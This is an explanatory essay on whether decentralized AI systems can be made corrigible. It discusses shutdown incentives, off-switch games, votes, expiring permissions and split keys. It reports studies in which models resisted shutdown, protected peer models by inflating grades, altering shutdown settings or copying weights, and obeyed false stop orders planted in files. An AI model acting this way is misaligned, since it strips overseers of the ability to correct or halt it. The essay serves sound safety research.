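A decentralized system would be corrigible if it changed or stopped when the right people called for it, even though none of them controlled it. Making every agent obey its host would not be enough, because the rest of the system could replace any agent that stopped and carry on. Researchers have set out fairly precise conditions for one agent with one overseer, but have made much less progress on systems whose hosts, users and governments disagree. Possible substitutes for an operator, such as votes and permissions that expire, can all fail.

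### The conditions for one agent

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can do more towards that goal while running. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set four conditions for an agent that would accept correction anyway. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later described a narrower shutdown problem with three conditions, which Thorstad restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

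| Condition | Source | Does it assume a single operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter or turn off the system | Soares and colleagues | Yes, since somebody has to count as the programmers |
| Do not manipulate or deceive the programmers | Soares and colleagues | As written, but an agent could be honest with everyone |
| Repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers | Soares and colleagues | Partly: the agent can make repairs alone but has to know whom to tell |
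| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system or shut it down, even as it builds new parts | Soares and colleagues | Yes |
| Shut down when someone presses the shutdown button | Thornley | No, but it assumes a button that works on the whole system |
| Neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the button | Thornley | No, but it is harder to check when many people share the decision |
| Otherwise pursue goals competently | Thornley | No |

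If an agent's rules sit in a contract that nobody can change, the agent meets the requirement to preserve its programmers' control because it takes no control away from anyone, but people still can't correct it.

Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent respect a shutdown button through its utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes that the agent tries to maximize. The formula would reward ordinary work until someone pressed the button, and reward shutting down after that. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from its work. If shutting down earns 60 points, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it earns 140, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the shutdown reward to exactly 100 removes both incentives in a simple case, but no proposal they examined met all their requirements.

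One requirement for corrigibility was that an agent should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Holtman explored this in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) using a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory could add a second assembly line under a sub-agent that either obeyed or ignored stop signals, at the same cost. An agent designed to accept its own shutdown had no preference between the two, because it planned as if nobody would ever press the stop button. Holtman added a penalty that made it choose the stoppable version. But the agent still had no reason to make a sub-agent stoppable if it built only engines, because the penalty depended on a score that counted finished cars.

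Holtman also proposed that an agent should maintain whatever equipment a shutdown needs. Without this condition, the simulated agent would not give up making even one car to save machinery that it would need only after someone pressed the shutdown button.

Another of Holtman's suggestions could work without an operator. If parts with a built-in stop function were always the cheapest on the open market, an agent would have a reason to buy them even if no one told it to. But sellers in many countries would have to cooperate, and an agent that wrote its own software would not need to buy any.

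### Why a machine might accept an off switch

An agent might also leave its off switch alone because it expects to learn something from the person who controls it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, *U*, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, and a stopped action is worth 0. The robot's options therefore have these expected values:

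- acting at once: E[*U*]
- switching itself off: 0
- letting the human decide: E[max(*U*, 0)]

max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so deferring to the human is never worse on average, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

For example, suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

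The argument assumes that the human makes reasonably good decisions. If the human stopped the robot at random, the robot would learn nothing from the decision and would do at least as well by deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

They left the effect of a second human to future work. As an illustration of what could happen, suppose a divided group takes the human's place. It stops a bad action with probability *p* and a good one with probability *f*. Deferring is then worth

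0.6 × 10 × (1 − *f*) − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p* − 6*f*

Acting at once is still worth 2, so deferring is better only if 4*p* is greater than 6*f*, which means the group must be more than one and a half times as likely to stop a bad action as a good one. A group that never reaches a decision has *p* = *f* = 0, and deferring to it is worth 2, the same as ignoring it. Deferring to a group that decides by coin toss is worth 1, and deferring to one that stops everything is worth 0.

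A group worth obeying must therefore be able to tell good actions from bad ones, not just be cautious. If competitors could join the group and vote to stop a useful system, *f* would rise, and even an agent that wanted only to help people would have a reason to bypass the group. A confident agent would be even harder to oversee. If it thought the action had a 90% chance of being good, deferring would be better only if *p* were more than nine times *f*. Even a group that stopped every bad action would fail this test if it also stopped one good action in eight.

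### When the agent's reasoning is wrong

An agent that obeys only when obeying looks worthwhile may disobey when its judgement is faulty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that makes one action look good whatever the human advises. The action has a 50% chance of being very harmful. So in 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the action it takes is very harmful, causing a loss of 50 points, or 2.5 points on average. The human can gain at most 2 points in the other cases, so the robot does more harm than good overall.

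Giving the human a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot ignores it. Hard-coding the robot to obey the command gives the human an expected gain of 0.9 points. But when Carey gave the robot a way to avoid the place where the command could reach it, the faulty version did so, and the expected result was negative again.

For a decentralized agent, moving to another host could be a detour of this kind. Copies of a model would also share the same error, so they might all ignore a command for the same reason.

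Thorstad thinks researchers have not yet shown why a machine about to cause a catastrophe would resist shutdown. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but the agent may have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that favour stopping. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when asked. A request to stop is also evidence to the agent that carrying on could be dangerous.

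These are good reasons not to assume that every capable agent will resist being shut down, but they are weaker for a system with no operator. The dog has one owner, while an agent in such a system may receive conflicting requests from thousands of people, some of whom are trying to sabotage it. Any one request is then much weaker evidence of danger.

Thorstad also objects that some solutions make agents less useful. Thornley and others have proposed training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent collecting coins can extend its run from two steps to five to collect more. An agent trained this way extends its run only about half the time, however many extra coins are available. A company could accept that loss for safety. In an open network, hosts who earn money from an agent's work would have a reason to choose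 a version without this training.

### What happens when agents interact?

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extended the off-switch game to two agents. Each can choose between two actions or ask a human to choose. The researchers call the system corrigible only if it has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both agents ask. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent could do better by changing its own choice alone. If there were a second equilibrium, the agents might settle into it and never ask.

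When each agent's best action did not depend on what the other did, both asked for supervision under a range of beliefs about the task and the human's reliability. But when the agents thought they might be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends on the other player's, under some conditions an agent became more willing to ask for supervision as the human became less reliable. Developers therefore can't safely predict how two agents will behave together by testing each one alone. The model has only one human, so it doesn't show what agents would do if their overseers disagreed.

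In experiments, AI models have sometimes resisted the shutdown of other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models office tasks that could lead to another model's shutdown. In one task, a model graded another's work, knowing that a low score would get the other model shut down. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other model by inflating its scores, changing the settings that controlled shutdown, or copying its weights to another server. The rates were higher when the other model had a record of cooperation, and reached 99% in some cases. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompts did not mention protecting other models.

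*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment with five of the models and mostly found the same pattern, but the rates differed from the original, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. It also replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad review, and the models protected the human about as much. This suggests that the models are generally reluctant to harm a colleague rather than loyal to other AIs.

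*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up to the original study, reports the same behaviour inside two existing coding tools. Researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford reportedly found that agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases, though AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports this second-hand from the German newspaper Bild.

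The scenarios were artificial, and telling a model about its history with a colleague may have encouraged it to be protective. But the results are a good reason not to let AI agents decide alone whether other agents should be shut down. This might be tempting in a decentralized network because agents could check each other far faster and more cheaply than people could.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told not to. Thorstad points out that the models were solving maths problems, so continuing did no serious harm, and that most of the resistance after a clear instruction came from one model, Grok 4. Another team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Clear instructions therefore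 seem to matter a great deal, and they are easier to give when one operator writes them.

### Do corrigible parts make a corrigible whole?

Every agent in a system could obey its host perfectly while the system kept running. Suppose a host in Canada tells an agent to stop, and it does. An agent in Finland notices that a piece of the work has no host and hires one in India, so the work continues despite the shutdown. Pluralis's training run replaced departing machines in much the same way.

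*Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from whether the system, including any sub-agents, has actually shut down. This allows for cases where the agent decides to obey but the system keeps running.

One remedy would be to forbid agents from replacing a part that somebody had stopped for safety reasons. Agents would then need to know why each part had stopped, since a network that never replaced broken machines would soon fail. Another remedy would be to have each agent relay any stop order to all the others. Any host could then shut down the whole system, including a malicious or frightened one. Requiring orders from several hosts would reduce this risk, but somebody would have to decide how many and which ones.

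A system can also be easy to stop even if its parts are not corrigible. Pluralis, for example, could have ended its run whatever the contributors' machines did. An agent that resists shutdown will still stop if somebody withdraws a service it needs to run.

Mathematical guarantees for single agents may also become weaker in a large system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a limit on the probability that an agent will violate its safety conditions, even if it creates other agents. But suppose each of 1,000 separately built agents had a 0.1% chance of a violation. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and one violating agent might be enough to restart the others.

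Nayebi also proves that no general method can tell whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible. This is a serious problem for open-weight systems, since any host can modify a copy. It is still possible to certify an agent's behaviour over a limited period, and to prove that it passed without revealing its private details. A network could require such a certificate from every host that joins, but this would not affect copies run outside it.

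### Whose orders count?

Most work on corrigibility assumes that an agent has one principal, the person or body whose instructions it should follow. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines an agentic system as one that gets its goal from "a human principal". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that research on shutdown typically assumes a single utility function.

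A decentralized system may have at least four kinds of principal. Hosts own the machines, token holders control the treasury, users rely on the service, and governments make the laws they all live under. Each could reasonably decide about its own part. A host could remove a machine, a user could end a conversation, and a court could ban the service within its country, but this doesn't settle who may stop the whole system.

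A vote may not settle it either. Suppose the choices are to keep the system running, restrict it or stop it. The hosts would prefer to keep it running, then to restrict it, then to stop it. The users would prefer to restrict it, then to stop it, then to keep it running. The government wants to stop it, but would rather keep it running than restrict it, because it fears that restrictions would delay a full ban. Two of the three groups prefer running to restricting, two prefer restricting to stopping, and two prefer stopping to running, so whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another.

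This is the voting paradox that the French mathematician Condorcet described in the 18th century. If the groups vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. An agent that chose the order of the votes could therefore get the result it wanted without deceiving anyone.

Conflicting instructions can also set agents against each other. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* reports that Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. Each agent was trying to complete its own task and assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began disabling each other's accounts and killing each other's programs.

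Even if people agree on who may stop a system, its agents still have to recognize a genuine order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of AI agents at work, mostly on programming tasks, and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The agents could ask to have the request's digital signature checked to confirm that it came from their operator. The researchers also ran smaller tests without signatures, and in some of these they hid a false order in a file or search result that the agent read. The next table gives the results for one set of tasks.

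| Model | Genuine orders ignored, with a signature check | Genuine orders ignored, without one | False orders obeyed, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

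When stop orders carried no signatures, the models that best obeyed real orders were the easiest to stop with false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of the real orders but obeyed most of the false ones, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed no false orders but ignored almost half of the real ones. The signature check made most models much more likely to obey real orders, though some agents confirmed that an order was real and carried on anyway, often to finish their work.

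Biyani and colleagues could use signatures because they told each agent which operator to trust. In a decentralized system, people would first have to agree on whose signatures count and on what an agent should do if it received two genuine but contradictory orders.

### Stopping by vote

One substitute for an operator is a vote among the system's participants. The number of votes needed to stop the system matters a lot. Suppose five reviewers replace the perfect overseer in the earlier example, where acting at once was worth 2 points and the overseer raised the value to 6. Each reviewer independently objects to 70% of bad actions and 20% of good ones.

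| Objections needed to stop the action | Chance of stopping a bad action | Chance of stopping a good action | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 97% | 26% | 4.30 |
| 3 | 84% | 6% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.7% | 4.07 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.03% | 2.67 |

A simple majority works best here. Letting any one reviewer stop the action is slightly worse than having no reviewers, because they would block two thirds of the good actions. These figures would be too optimistic if the reviewers relied on the same misleading report, because they would make the same mistakes.

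Votes with thousands of participants often require a quorum, a minimum turnout, so that a few people can't decide for everyone. But if too few people vote on a shutdown, the system keeps running, so opponents can block the shutdown by staying home. In 2005 Italy held a referendum on its fertility-treatment law that needed more than half of eligible voters to take part. Church leaders urged people not to vote, turnout was about 26%, and the referendum failed although most of those who took part voted for change.

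An agent with its own money could also campaign or buy voting tokens. In Holtman's simulation, an agent without safeguards made fewer cars so that it could lobby against its button being pressed. With enough lobbying power, it delayed the decision for the factory's whole simulated lifetime. A network could ban agents from voting, but it would struggle to enforce the ban if tokens did not identify their owners. Votes can also be slow. Ethereum's users took 33 days to reverse The DAO theft. An emergency pause key is faster but restores some central control.

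### Permission that expires

A system could instead stop unless somebody kept renewing its permission to run. Holtman describes an agent that regularly receives a signed message from an operations centre. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a press of its stop button.

This would make the No-Off Problem easier, because hosts would no longer have to agree to stop. It would also work on copies nobody had found, as long as they still contained the check. If each permission lasted a day, every such copy would stop within 24 hours of the last renewal.

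The same feature would let an attacker stop the system by blocking the messages for a day. Making each permission last longer would make accidental shutdowns less likely but slow deliberate ones. Holtman also acknowledges that an agent could steal the signing key and set up a fake operations centre. With an open-weight model, a host could remove the check, so expiry would stop only the copies whose hosts left the check in place or whose hardware enforced it.

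People might also renew the permission out of habit. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that emergency powers, from the Roman dictatorship to modern constitutions, have tended to expand and become normal when their safeguards weakened. Officials who had renewed an AI system's permission every day for three years might similarly stop asking whether the system was still safe.

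Whoever sends the messages is also close to being an operator, and has the same opportunities to abuse that power as someone who holds a central switch.

### Keys split among trustees

Several trustees could share this power. Cryptographers can divide a key so that, for example, any three of five trustees can use it together but two cannot. The trustees could live in different countries, which would make it harder for one government to control them all.

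Suppose each trustee has an 80% chance of responding to an emergency within an hour. The chance that at least three of the five respond is about 94%, but the chance that all five do is only 33%. Now suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each trustee. The attacker would have a 41% chance of corrupting at least one, but less than a 1% chance of corrupting three or more. Requiring three signatures therefore protects fairly well against both unresponsive and corrupted trustees, provided that they fail independently.

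Trustees can also lose their keys. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts in this technology, had to rerun an election because one of its three trustees lost their part of the key, and all three parts were needed to read the result. If an AI system stopped only on the trustees' order, a similar loss could permanently remove the off switch, and people might not discover this until they tried to stop the system.

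Split keys also work only on systems that require a key. Five trustees could pause a smart contract that accepted their signatures, or stop renewing an agent's permission. They would have no more power than anyone else over a copy that could run without their approval.

### A right to leave

Hosts could also have a guaranteed right to withdraw without losing their deposits. This would keep the system from trapping people who came to believe it was dangerous, and would respect their authority over their own machines. But as the earlier pooled-model example showed, a system can easily survive losing half its hosts.

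Hosts could coordinate by promising to leave if enough others made the same promise. In a pooled model with ten hosts for each piece, ten promises could be enough to stop the model, if they all came from the hosts of one piece and no replacements or backups were available. Nobody would have to give up income until leaving was likely to stop the model.

This plan would fail if one of the ten hosts refused to leave. As the others left, the last host would become more valuable to everyone still using the model and could demand a higher payment to stay. The right to leave therefore gives the most power to the host least willing to leave. It could also cause an unwanted shutdown if a fall in the token's price made many hosts leave at once.

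### Limits set in advance

Designers can reduce the need for a fast shutdown by limiting what a system can do before anyone stops it, as Costanza's creator did. If an agent can spend at most $1,000 a day and people need 33 days to stop it, it can spend no more than $33,000 before then. The limit works even if the principals never agree.

But limiting each agent's spending does not cap the system's total. If the agent could make 1,000 copies of itself, each with its own allowance, together they could spend $1 million a day. A shared treasury would prevent this by applying one limit to all of them, though only to money that passed through it. Spending limits also do little to prevent harm that costs almost nothing, such as publishing stolen medical records or persuading someone to commit a crime.

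Limits that nobody can change may also turn out to be wrong. A cap of $1,000 a day could become too generous if computing became much cheaper, since the agent could then do more with the same money. But anyone who can lower the cap may also be able to raise it. Designers could avoid this by letting trustees tighten the limits but never loosen them. The trustees, or an attacker who stole their keys, could then reduce the agent's allowance to zero, which would stop its spending for good.
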